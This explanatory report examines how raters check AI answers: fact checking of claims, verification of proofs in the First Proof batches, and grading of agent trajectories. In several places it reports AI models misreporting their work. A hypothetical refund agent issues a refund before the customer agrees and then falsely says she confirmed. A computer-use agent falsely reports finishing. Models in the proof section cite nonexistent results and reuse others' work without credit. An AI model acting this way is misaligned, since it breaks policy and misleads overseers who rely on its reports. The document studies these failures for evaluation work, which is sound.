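Precision also doesn't show how errors are spread across answers. In Wilde and colleagues' test, an average of 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims were false, but its answers contained about 17 claims each, and 41% of answers had at least one false claim. Software made these judgements and was stricter than the experts, so the true shares may be lower. The share of answers with a false claim is more useful to someone acting on a single answer.

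### Do the true statements fit the case?

A rater can have to reject an answer even after confirming every sentence in it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, cited earlier, gives several examples. Ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of experience each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. They then spent two hours assessing a question-answering system's replies aloud. One expert asked how diffractive optics are made, and the system described what they do. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," the expert said. Another asked about the benefits of a safety device in normal operation, and the system did not recognise that the device works only in a crash.

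Experts could also say what was missing. In an earlier phase of the *Expert Schema* study, an answer about testing an array of microphones left out the array's main trial run. The model developer on the team noted that the answer lacked detail and crucial information. The expert named the missing test and explained that most of the lessons for improving the array had come from it. A careful non-specialist can sometimes tell that an answer is incomplete, as the developer did, without being able to say what is missing.

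The same experts compared the system's statements with their papers, and several paid close attention to numbers and equations. But only one of the ten checked the citations without being prompted, although the system had invented author names, journals and page numbers. The researchers then gave them a 34-question checklist based on errors found earlier. This time eight experts identified invented citation details, according to the study's table, though its text mentions only five. The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because the experts had also had more time with the answers by then. They found the checklist tiring to use.

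These experts had written the papers in question, so lack of knowledge cannot explain why they missed the invented citations. They may not have expected a model to invent references, and checking bibliographic details takes time. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model, so current models may well invent fewer references. But the study suggests that evaluators should not assume a specialist will check clerical details such as references without being asked.

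### From FActScore to current claim checkers

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, made claim splitting a standard method. They asked three systems for biographies and paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check each fact against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42% of InstructGPT's facts, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71% of those from the search-based PerplexityAI. They then wrote software that estimated these percentages with an error below 2%, and used it on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

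The method rested on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. These are roughly true for biographies. But the claims in the metformin answer are not equally important, and a search of the open web would find both old and new versions of the rule, which contradict each other.

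SAFE, released in 2024, checks answers on topics beyond biographies. A language model splits an answer into facts, rewrites vague references, drops irrelevant facts and searches Google repeatedly for each remaining fact. It then judges each fact from the short extracts in the search results. VeriScore, from the same year, checks only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

These programs do poorly on specialist research. Huang and colleagues tested them on 621 claims from 15 AI-written reports in fields such as public health and control theory. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE was right on 55.9% and VeriScore on 52.5%. Given the mix of claims in the test, marking every one as supported would have scored about 59%. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread over a whole paper and seldom fits in a search extract.

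Newer checkers read the documents. Huang and colleagues' own program reads the whole report for context, searches for papers and asks follow-up questions about each one. It was right on 83.4% of the claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost about $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $230. The comparison may favor the program somewhat, because specialists had revised the test's labels after seeing evidence from the program's earlier runs.

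News is also hard to check. Wilde and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that can search the web. Measured against the experts' final labels, its F1, averaged over the two verdicts, was 0.69. It rejected too many claims that the experts had accepted. But a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found 60% correct or at least arguable, so some of the apparent errors were the experts' mistakes.

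The scores also depend on how the test is set up. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source of evidence, the target number of facts or the model judge affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

### When a search engine is enough

Lay raters with a search engine, or software, are arguably good enough to check facts that anyone can look up, and much of the evidence supports this. When two of Min and colleagues' freelancers checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts. Medical training does not guarantee skill at searching. *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills* cites a survey in which general practitioners named poor search skills, time pressure and too much information among their main obstacles.

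The strongest support comes from Huang and colleagues' test of specialists working alone, all PhD-level researchers who had published in the field of the reports they checked. Huang's team hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. The team had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so a rater who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. Most of the specialists' mistakes must therefore have been false claims that they accepted. Each specialist had 40 claims per report to check, plus the hidden ones, and that workload may explain more of the mistakes than any gap in their knowledge.

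The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence that software had gathered. In the first such round, they corrected 32 of their wrong verdicts after seeing a correct one from the software. When the software was wrong, they kept 19 correct verdicts and abandoned four. After three rounds with increasingly capable software, they were right on 90.9% of the claims. Some of the gain may come from rechecking the same claims each round. Huang and colleagues did not give the hidden claims to lay raters, so the test doesn't show how a careful non-specialist would have done with the same evidence.

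The reply holds for claim 6 and for most routine facts, where paying a physician to open a link would be a waste. It is weaker for claim 3, because a lay rater's search may lead to the old rule, and weaker still for the scan warning, because the answer omits it and the rater has nothing to look up. But once a physician has written down that answers about starting metformin must use eGFR and must mention contrast scans, a lay rater or a program can check both points in a thousand answers. The physician would be needed again for a patient the note does not cover, such as one with liver disease.

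## How does a rater check a long chain of reasoning?

A rater can check most claims in a technical answer one at a time, but the steps of an argument depend on each other, so one false step can invalidate every later step that relies on it. The quickest check is to compare the final answer with the reference answer and ignore the working. A more careful rater tests every step, or looks for the first step that fails and reports where it is.

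A rater with a reference answer needs little knowledge of the subject to check a final answer against it. Some evaluations grade only the final answer even without a reference. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) includes such instructions for a model judge that grades contest mathematics. The judge may use the written reasoning to decide whether to trust the final answer, but must give no credit for method or rigour.

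Mathematicians who referee a paper have to check every step before they can call its argument sound. They may be able to reject it early, because one step that nobody can repair is enough to make the argument fail.

Finding the first error in a chain of reasoning shows a developer where the model went wrong. In ProcessBench, a test described in *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026), the task is to identify the first wrong sentence in a solution or judge the whole solution correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) defines the first error as the earliest numbered step that makes a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps.

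### Why length matters

Suppose each step of an argument has a probability e of being wrong, and an error in one step doesn't make an error in another more likely. An argument of n steps is then wholly sound with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each of 30 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The table gives this chance for other lengths and error rates.

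| Steps | 0.1% error per step | 1% error per step | 5% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 21% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | under 1% |

If a rater spot-checks ten of the 30 steps and finds no errors, the chance that the whole argument is sound rises only from 74% to 82%, because the other 20 steps are still untested.

Real errors are probably not spread so evenly. Suppose that 29 of the 30 steps are routine and fail 0.2% of the time, while one is hard and fails 20% of the time. The argument is then sound about 75% of the time, almost the same as before. But if a rater checks the hard step and finds it correct, the chance that the argument is sound rises to 94%, whereas in the even case checking any single step adds less than one point. A rater who can tell which step is hard can therefore remove most of the doubt by checking that step, though identifying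 it usually takes knowledge of the field.

### A right answer from an invalid argument

Here is an invented solution to a standard physics question: how small must a star of mass M become before light can no longer escape? G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light.

1. A body of mass m at distance r from the star's centre needs an energy of GMm/r to escape the star's gravity.
2. A body moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv².
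3. The body just escapes when the two are equal, so ½mv² = GMm/r, which gives r = 2GM/v².
4. Light moves at speed c, so light just escapes from r = 2GM/c².
5. Light cannot escape from a smaller star, so the critical radius is 2GM/c².

The answer is correct. Physicists call this distance the Schwarzschild radius, and for the Sun it is about 3 km. The algebra is correct, the units work out, and the formulas in steps 1 and 2 appear in school textbooks. A rater with an answer key would pass the solution, and so would a rater who knew school physics and checked every line.

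The argument is still invalid. The formula ½mv² is accurate only well below the speed of light. Light has no mass, so cancelling m in step 3 means dividing by zero. The formula in step 1 comes from Newton's theory of gravity, which breaks down where gravity is this strong. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives the same radius for different reasons, so the mistakes happen to offset each other. To see the problem, the rater has to know the conditions under which each formula holds, which are not given in any of the five steps.

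Someone who trusted the method because its answer was right could be badly wrong on the next question. Treating light as a fast Newtonian particle predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity predicts twice as much, about 1.75 arcseconds, and observations match the relativistic figure.

It is also hard to say which step fails first, even for physicists who agree that the argument fails. One might name step 1, because its formula is false near such a star. Another might name step 4, because steps 1 to 3 work for a slow rocket leaving an ordinary planet, and the error begins when the argument is applied to light.

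### From labelled steps to research proofs

In 2023, OpenAI published PRM800K, an early and influential dataset of about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Yeadon and colleagues credit the research behind it with showing that a model learns more from labels on steps than from labels on final results. Research proofs are much harder to label, because only a few people may know enough to follow any given one.

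First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, has tested AI on such proofs three times in 2026 and graded them differently each time. For the first batch, in February, the mathematicians took ten questions from their own work. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had not published the proofs. They posted the questions, invited anyone to try them, and released their own solutions about a week later.

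Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set no formal grading scheme in *First Proof*. They pointed out that a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert had to assess each answer, and comparing it with the mathematicians' own solution would not have been enough. One method in *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* matches each sentence of an expert's solution to sentences in the answer, and passes the answer if the matches are good enough. A correct proof that took a different route would match poorly and might fail.

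OpenAI and Google both posted attempts at all ten problems. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI first thought five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct, then six, and that mathematicians found possible holes in one of the six.

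The kinds of mistakes in the proofs, more than their length, made them hard to vet. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who did not help run the test, told Scientific American that models cite published results as if they were stronger than they are, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. Referees learn where to look from the mistakes people make, and they usually have some reason to trust a mathematician who uses the vocabulary fluently on the basics, but that trust can be misplaced when a model wrote the proof.

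It was also unclear how much of the work the models had done. OpenAI says in *first proof submissions* that it asked its model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after hearing from experts, to make them easier to verify, and that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. This helped readers, but it also meant that experts had already influenced some of the proofs that other experts were judging.

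Missing citations were another problem. The contributor of the tenth question, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, found that two AI systems had solved it with a published technique that neither cited. The contributor's own solution had not used the technique, and the only clue was the similarity between the two answers.

### Thirty referees in June

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and copied the review process of a mathematics journal (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Four AI systems attempted ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. One system produced no solution to one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions to grade.

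The people who wrote the problems suggested mathematicians who knew the field, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees did most of the reading at a two-day meeting at Harvard. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own verdicts, and the editors then settled on one verdict for each solution.

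At two or three reports each, the 39 solutions needed between 78 and 117 reports. Each referee had up to four solutions to read, of up to 12 pages each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the cheapest of the four systems, produced its ten solutions for $117, or about $12 each. Paying a specialist to read one of them carefully would cost more than that, even at a modest hourly rate.

Referees chose between four verdicts:

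| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that someone can readily correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody could clearly salvage |

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors gave them a test. A revision was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician with the relevant knowledge to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

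A referee has to spot a gap and also know how hard it is to fill, which depends on what tools the field already has. In one solution to the second problem, a reviewer noted an unclear step that, on further analysis, followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A mathematician from another field might have noticed the same gap but been unable to tell whether it was trivial or fatal.

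The organisers counted the top two verdicts as passes. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass, and two more received at least one verdict of major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. One solution in probability theory impressed the referees. It was correct but took a different route from the human proof, so a rater comparing it with the reference solution could easily have marked it down.

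The referees often complained that the systems worked through routine parts in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest steps. Some solutions offered no justification for a key claim beyond "standard arguments". One proved statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove, and was so pedantic that the referees lost the train of thought. In the example with 29 routine steps and one hard one, such a proof contains a lot of reassuring text about the 29, so a reader who gives every line equal attention will spend most of the time where errors are least likely.

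The systems also cited papers that did not contain the results they relied on. One solution to the third problem, in discrete probability, relied on two lemmas it attributed to published work. Neither lemma seemed to appear in the cited sources, and the referees built an explicit counterexample to one. All three referees recommended rejection. A rater who only confirmed that the cited papers existed would have missed the problem, as with the legal citations in Manrique and colleagues' test.

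Some rejections took less work. One system tried to prove that the answer to the first problem was no. The answer is yes, so anyone with the reference answer could have caught the error. For the second problem, the same system relied on a published theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The theorem did not apply to the kind of map in the question, which only someone who understood its conditions could see.

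The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. In 12 of these, at least one citation was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. Several solutions to the second problem followed a recent paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz without crediting it, sometimes line by line and with the same diagram labels. One reviewer found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited related papers but not the reviewer's own.

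Under the June rules, a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. That verdict could therefore mean either that a proof had a small mathematical error or that it was correct but borrowed without credit in a way that would probably have led a journal to reject a human author's paper. The published results distinguished the two cases, but the verdict alone did not.

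### Separate scores in October

First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems on ten new problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. The testers let each system run for 24 hours without human input. In October, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, and that a solution passed at 0.5.

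Most of the systems were harnesses, software that calls one or more models many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. The models listed come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Main models | Problems passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model, queried directly | 7 |
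| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | 0 |

The separate scores for correctness and scholarship diverged. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, the best system overall, had adequate citations in seven, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. A mathematician who has to understand a proof and build on it needs the exposition score, though someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true can ignore it.

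The October batch also introduced negative marks. First Proof's stated reason was to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. If a right proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, the expected score for submitting a proof with probability p of being right is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Submitting therefore raises the expected score only when p is above 50%. Without negative marks, a system loses nothing by submitting a proof that is very unlikely to be right.

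Negative marks also roughly account for the time readers lose to wrong proofs. Siege declined five of the ten problems and scored zero on each of those, which spared the referees between 10 and 15 reports. Humanize's solutions all contained major errors, and the referees had to read enough of each solution to find a major error.

The number of problems passed does not distinguish a blank from a wrong proof, so Siege scores three out of ten even though it was right on three of the five problems it attempted. A mathematician who plans to check every proof by hand might reasonably prefer Siege to a system with four passes and six wrong proofs. With only five attempts, though, Siege's 60% is a very rough estimate.

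### Finding the first false step

First Proof's referees judged whole arguments. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists identify the first wrong step in an argument, and found that specialists often disagree about which step that is.

The material came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. The researchers kept text-only physics questions with exact answers that required several steps of reasoning, and dropped those that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all of them in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. The researchers added no errors to the ones the models made.

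Each solution received two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first false step, if there was one. Physicists with relevant expertise labelled 174 of the solutions, and limited resources kept them from covering the rest. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 after debating each one. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which label came from the physicists and which from the models. (Other models gave advice at this stage.)

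The labelling rules came out of a pilot in which six annotators, trained with worked examples and a video, independently labelled the same 18 solutions. The table compares how often pairs of annotators agreed in the pilot with how often the physicists and the models agreed in the main study.

| Question | Pilot: pairs of annotators | Main study: physicists and models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
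| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

Chance agreement differs between the questions, so the percentages make the contrast look smaller than it is. If the physicists and the models used each label about as often as it appears in the final standard, chance agreement would be roughly 55% on the final answer and 50% on whether there is an error. Yeadon and colleagues estimate it at 15% for the exact step. With these figures, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.90 in the main study for the final answer, 0.58 for whether there is an error and 0.43 for the exact step.

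In the pilot, agreement on the step rose to 64.3% when the researchers counted neighbouring steps as a match, so part of the disagreement is about where a mistake begins. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it. The final rules allow this, but a false claim made along the way still counts as an error. The annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but the researchers dropped the question because they gave the same rating 92% of the time.

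These rules differ from the ones mathematicians apply to proofs. Under the physics rules, a false remark counts as an error even if nothing depends on it. A referee called the description of the strategy in one of First Proof's June solutions misleading at best and perhaps simply false, but considered this "not serious" because no technical step used the description, and rated the solution essentially flawless. The physics rules also do not count a plausible claim as an error merely because the solution fails to justify it, so a proof that skips its hardest step could pass under them, while a referee would send it back.

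### How often does a right answer hide a false step?

Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (about 16%) contained a false step. In most of the 24, the mistake did not affect the conclusion. Eight of the errors were in an exploratory passage or were repaired later in the solution, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer.

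Only two solutions, or 1.3% of those with the right answer, lacked a valid argument for it. One question, about a model of a violin, asked among other things whether the frequency of a vibration goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The AI answered "down" because the vibration's amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but the reason is that the mute adds mass.

The other question asked how many values in a list of possible energies, from a theory with extra dimensions of space, are below 14. The AI wrongly assumed that all the values except zero come in identical pairs. The two that mattered were different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the AI's count of three was still correct.

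These are small numbers, and the lead author decided the first-error label in 16 of the 24 cases. The people and models who made the labels also knew the reference answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers. The true share of right answers with a false step could therefore be somewhat higher than 16%.

The researchers then tested whether knowing the answer helps a checker find errors in the reasoning. Eight language models looked for errors with and without the reference answer. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of sound solutions passed, for which guessing gives 50%. The score rose from 64% without the answer to 80% with it. But the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions with a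 right answer and a false step, the checkers caught no more errors when they had the answer, and possibly fewer. A program that only compared final answers would have missed all 24 but still scored 89%, because it would have caught all 83 wrong answers and raised no false alarms.

In a second test, the researchers took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the checkers that those answers were correct. The checkers flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they were given the true answers. In 177 cases, a checker had earlier found the exact false step without any reference answer. When given the false reference answer, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

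Yeadon and colleagues ran these tests on software, so it's an open question how strongly a reference answer sways a human specialist. A simple precaution is to have raters judge the argument before they see the reference answer.

The checkers did slightly worse when they saw each solution step by step, with the later steps hidden, than when they read the whole solution. One reason is that the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of an error does. A checker that wrongly objects to one sound step in 100 will object to about 26% of sound 30-step arguments. One of the weaker models flagged about 82% of the sound solutions in this test.

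### When is a right final answer enough?

Checking the final answer is often enough when the reference answer is known and the user needs only the answer. In Yeadon and colleagues' data, 152 of 154 right answers had a valid argument behind them, though some contained a slip. At that rate, a specialist would have to read about 230 right-answer solutions to have a 95% chance of finding one without a valid argument. That much reading would be hard to justify for an evaluation that only measures how often a model solves such problems. The exception is when the answer key is in doubt. Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

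Their questions were a favourable case, however, because the researchers had excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. If a model can solve 30% of the problems in a test and guesses on the rest, with a 1% chance of each guess being right, about 98% of its right answers come from real solutions. If the questions are yes-or-no, half the guesses succeed, and only 46% of its right answers come from real solutions. Both of the physics solutions that lacked a valid argument had answers that were easy to guess, "down" in one case and a small whole number in the other.

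Several of First Proof's June problems were yes-or-no questions. One asked whether a certain mathematical space is contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point. The answer is no, and the authors found a counterexample after two or three hours of trying to prove that the space was contractible. A system that answered "no" without a counterexample would have matched the reference answer but contributed almost nothing.

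A correct answer is also not enough when someone will reuse the reasoning, as when a student learns a method from a worked solution, a mathematician builds on a lemma, or a developer trains a model on its own written steps. Nor is it enough when people read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is behaving properly. Yeadon and colleagues compare their 24 cases with reward hacking, in which a model gets an acceptable result by an illegitimate route. In both, the result alone doesn't show how the model reached it, though the mistakes in their study were ordinary ones and the models were not trying to hide them.

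An open problem may have no reference answer, so a rater can only judge the argument itself. Formal proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a proof written in a special language, can do much of this work. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research* that an accepted proof does not show that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) also report in *On mass-produced math* that only 42% of the 372 open problems for which OpenAI published results in October 2026 had a complete Lean certificate. For the rest, a mathematician who knows the field still has to read the proof, starting with the hardest step.

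## How does a rater decide whether an agent completed its task?

A referee can judge a proof by reading it, but an agent also edits files, moves money or sends emails, so the rater has to check those changes as well as the trajectory (the record of the run). The rater judges five things separately, because an agent can pass four and fail the fifth: whether the end state is right, whether the agent followed the rules, whether it changed anything else, whether its report of the work is true, and whether the deliverable meets a professional's standard.

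### A refund that ends correctly

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent handles refunds under three rules. It must match the customer's email address to the order before discussing the order. It must state the amount and destination of a refund and wait for the customer to agree before issuing it. It may refund only the card used to pay.

A customer gives an order number and says her $85 coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid. The agent asks for her email address, she gives it, and it matches the order. The agent asks whether the grinder still works. She says it does, and asks whether the shop would refund the whole price or only part of it. In the sixth turn, the agent refunds $85 to her card and tells her the money is on its way. She thanks it and asks how long that will take. In the eighth and last turn, the agent estimates three to five working days and says it issued the refund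 after she had confirmed the amount.

The database now shows one $85 refund to the right card, an order marked as refunded, and no other change. A program that compared these records with the expected ones would pass the run. But the agent broke the second rule in the sixth turn, when the customer had only asked a question and might have preferred a new lid. The agent's last message is also false, because she never confirmed anything.

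Repeating the test would not reveal that the agent broke the rule if the person or program playing the customer always accepts the refund, because the rule exists for customers who would refuse it.

### What the rater compares

Software can often check the end state. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. When a conversation ends, a program compares the database with a known goal state and checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price. People worked out the goal states in advance, so if someone misread the shop's policy, the program will fail agents that read it correctly.

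To find out whether the agent changed anything else, the rater has to compare all the records from before and after the run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test from Apple in which agents work with images and 511 tools in simulated apps, includes such a check. A program matches the agent's changes to the expected ones and calculates precision, recall and F1, as in a claim check. Suppose the refund agent should make two changes, one to the order and one to the list of refunds, but pays the customer twice. Two of its three changes match, so precision is 67%, recall is 100% and F1 is 80%, which is high given that the customer was paid twice. If the agent had instead issued a voucher, in a table where the task called for no changes, the program would have set the score to zero.

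Ma and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which a model judge marks each run on five criteria: whether the agent completed the task, got the details right, used its tools properly, avoided side effects and reported accurate information. A run passes only if it meets all five. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model they tested, averaged 0.85 on F1 but passed only 48.8% of the 258 tasks. Requiring all five can easily produce such a gap, since an agent that met each criterion 87% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five only about half the time.

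Whether the agent followed the rules usually depends on the order of events, so the rater has to check the trajectory against the policy. In the refund example, the final records would look the same if the agent had waited for a yes.

To check whether the agent's report is true, the rater compares its claims with the logged results. Ma and colleagues told their judge to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's own account. This distinction matters in long jobs. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to reorder a user's usual meal. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and kept building on that mistake. The error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

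The rater also needs a record that shows what the agent did. Agents that operate a computer can click through windows or type commands, and the commands may leave little trace in screenshots. Hu and colleagues argue that scoring from screenshots therefore underestimates these agents. They note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an official score of 45.1% on one set of computer tasks and reached 85.0% once the judge could also read commands and their output. But the higher score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If the official score came from single attempts, and attempts were independent, three tries alone would raise 45.1% to about 83%. Attempts at the same task are unlikely to be independent, so extra tries probably added less than that. The fuller record therefore probably helped, though by much less than the two scores suggest.

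### A deadline the client did not ask about

The professional's standard is the hardest layer to check from the outside. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests built on professional work, includes a tax case about Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to sell it. She asked an agent whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly concluded that both dates would meet the residence requirement for a tax break that can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain.

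Under the usual American rule, the seller must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. For a sale in October 2026, the five years begin in October 2021, and Anna lived in the condo for the first two years and ten months, assuming she had already lived there for many years without a break. If she sold in January 2027, she would have two years and seven months. Each month of delay removes a month of residence, so at the end of August 2027 she would have exactly two years left, and after that she could lose the exclusion. At a tax rate of 15%, losing $250,000 of it would cost her $37,500.

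The agent did not mention the deadline. A rater who checked its arithmetic would find no mistake, and one who looked up the two-year rule could confirm that both dates satisfy it. Neither would have much reason to ask what happens in September 2027. Someone who advises home sellers would, because sales fall through and buyers ask for more time. In Surge's test, OpenAI's Astra overlooked the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus found it in all five.

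Surge sells evaluations, training data and expert labor to AI developers, so it benefits from examples where only an expert would notice the fault. But anyone can check the tax reasoning in this example.

In another of Surge's tasks, the client is a company that services silos. It assumes that it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log of its crews' jobs shows work in five states, which is relevant to where it owes tax. A rater who doesn't know that a dispatch log can matter to a tax return has no reason to look for one.

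Tax experts write Surge's tasks and the criteria for grading them, and each task goes through three layers of expert review. Once a criterion requires the August 2027 deadline, a lay rater can check for it, as with the physician's note on metformin. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. The best agent in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. With 20 criteria, an agent could miss one and still pass, and in a simple count a missed deadline matters no more than an unlabelled worksheet column.

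Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (2026) publishes a rubric and a model deliverable for each of its 480 tasks, which come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In other evaluations, professionals compare the agent's deliverable with a colleague's.

### Who can judge each layer

The two cases fail at different layers, and the raters who could catch the failures need different knowledge.

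| Layer | Refund | Condo advice | Knowledge the rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the end state right? | Yes | Yes, the comparison of the two dates is correct | Tools |
| Did the agent follow the rules? | No, it issued the refund before the customer agreed | No rule at issue | Policy |
| Did it change anything else? | No | Nothing to change | Tools |
| Is its report true? | No, the customer never confirmed the amount | Yes | Tools |
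| Does the deliverable meet a professional's standard? | Yes | No, it leaves out the deadline | Profession |

A rater who knows the tools can open the files, query the database and read a log of commands. Policy is easier to teach. The shop's three rules fit in a short paragraph, and a careful lay rater who had them could find the one the agent broke. An airline's fare rules would take longer to learn, but they are also written down. Professional knowledge can't be written out for a rater like this, because nobody can list in advance every deadline that might matter to every client.

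The layers also overlap in real jobs. If an agent prepares a tax return, the end state is the return itself, so even the first check, whether it is right, takes a tax specialist.

Most human studies of agents' work have used people who know the tools. Ma and colleagues' raters had substantial experience designing and developing agents that use tools, Pisupati and colleagues hired data scientists, and Hu and colleagues used graduate students in AI. Their results are evidence about checking records and logs, but give little indication of whether tax advisers would agree on what Anna needed to hear.

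### How long it takes to judge one run

In Pisupati and colleagues' study, three annotators, each with more than ten years' experience in data science and language processing, reviewed 225 trajectories in which model judges had already flagged steps as errors. The annotators decided whether each flag was right, pointed to a real error but explained it badly, or should not have been there. They needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service trajectory and 30 minutes for one in which the agent wrote code to analyse data. At those rates, the whole set would take about 82 hours.

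Those times are for checking a list of suspected errors. The researchers left out trajectories with no flags because judging them would have required the original, more laborious evaluation. The annotators' labels therefore measure how often the flags were right, but not how many errors the judges missed.

Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours for judging one trajectory (the record of an agent's work) from scratch on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real software. An experienced engineer would need about one hour to do the task itself. This difference is partly why evaluators prefer to check the end state.

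The time a rater needs also depends on what comes with the record. Ma and colleagues had three specialists independently judge the same 100 trajectories, giving each one the criteria for completing the task and a list of differences between the expected and actual database changes. The specialists traced the cause of each difference in the trajectory and decided whether it mattered. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.78), but raters without such a list would first have to find the differences, and might agree less often.

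### Finding the step that went wrong

Ten graduate students labelled the failed runs in Hu and colleagues' study of agents that operate a computer. For each run, a student marked every criterion as passed or failed, then identified the root cause, the first step where the failure became visible, and the type of error, citing the steps that supported each label. The study defines the root cause as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have finished the task.

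In 619 failures by six agents, the first visible sign appeared a median of 17 steps after the root cause. Of the failures that became visible at all, 60% showed no evidence until the last step. A rater who reads forward until something looks wrong will usually have passed the mistake many steps earlier.

The hidden errors were mostly bad decisions. Planning and perception errors made up 57.3% of the root causes, as when an agent chose records from the wrong year or created events in the wrong calendar application. Another 23.5% involved how the agent ended the task, and only 19.1% were execution errors, such as clicking in the wrong place. Raters can miss a record from the wrong year because it looks just like one from the right year, while a wrong click tends to show up in the next screenshot.

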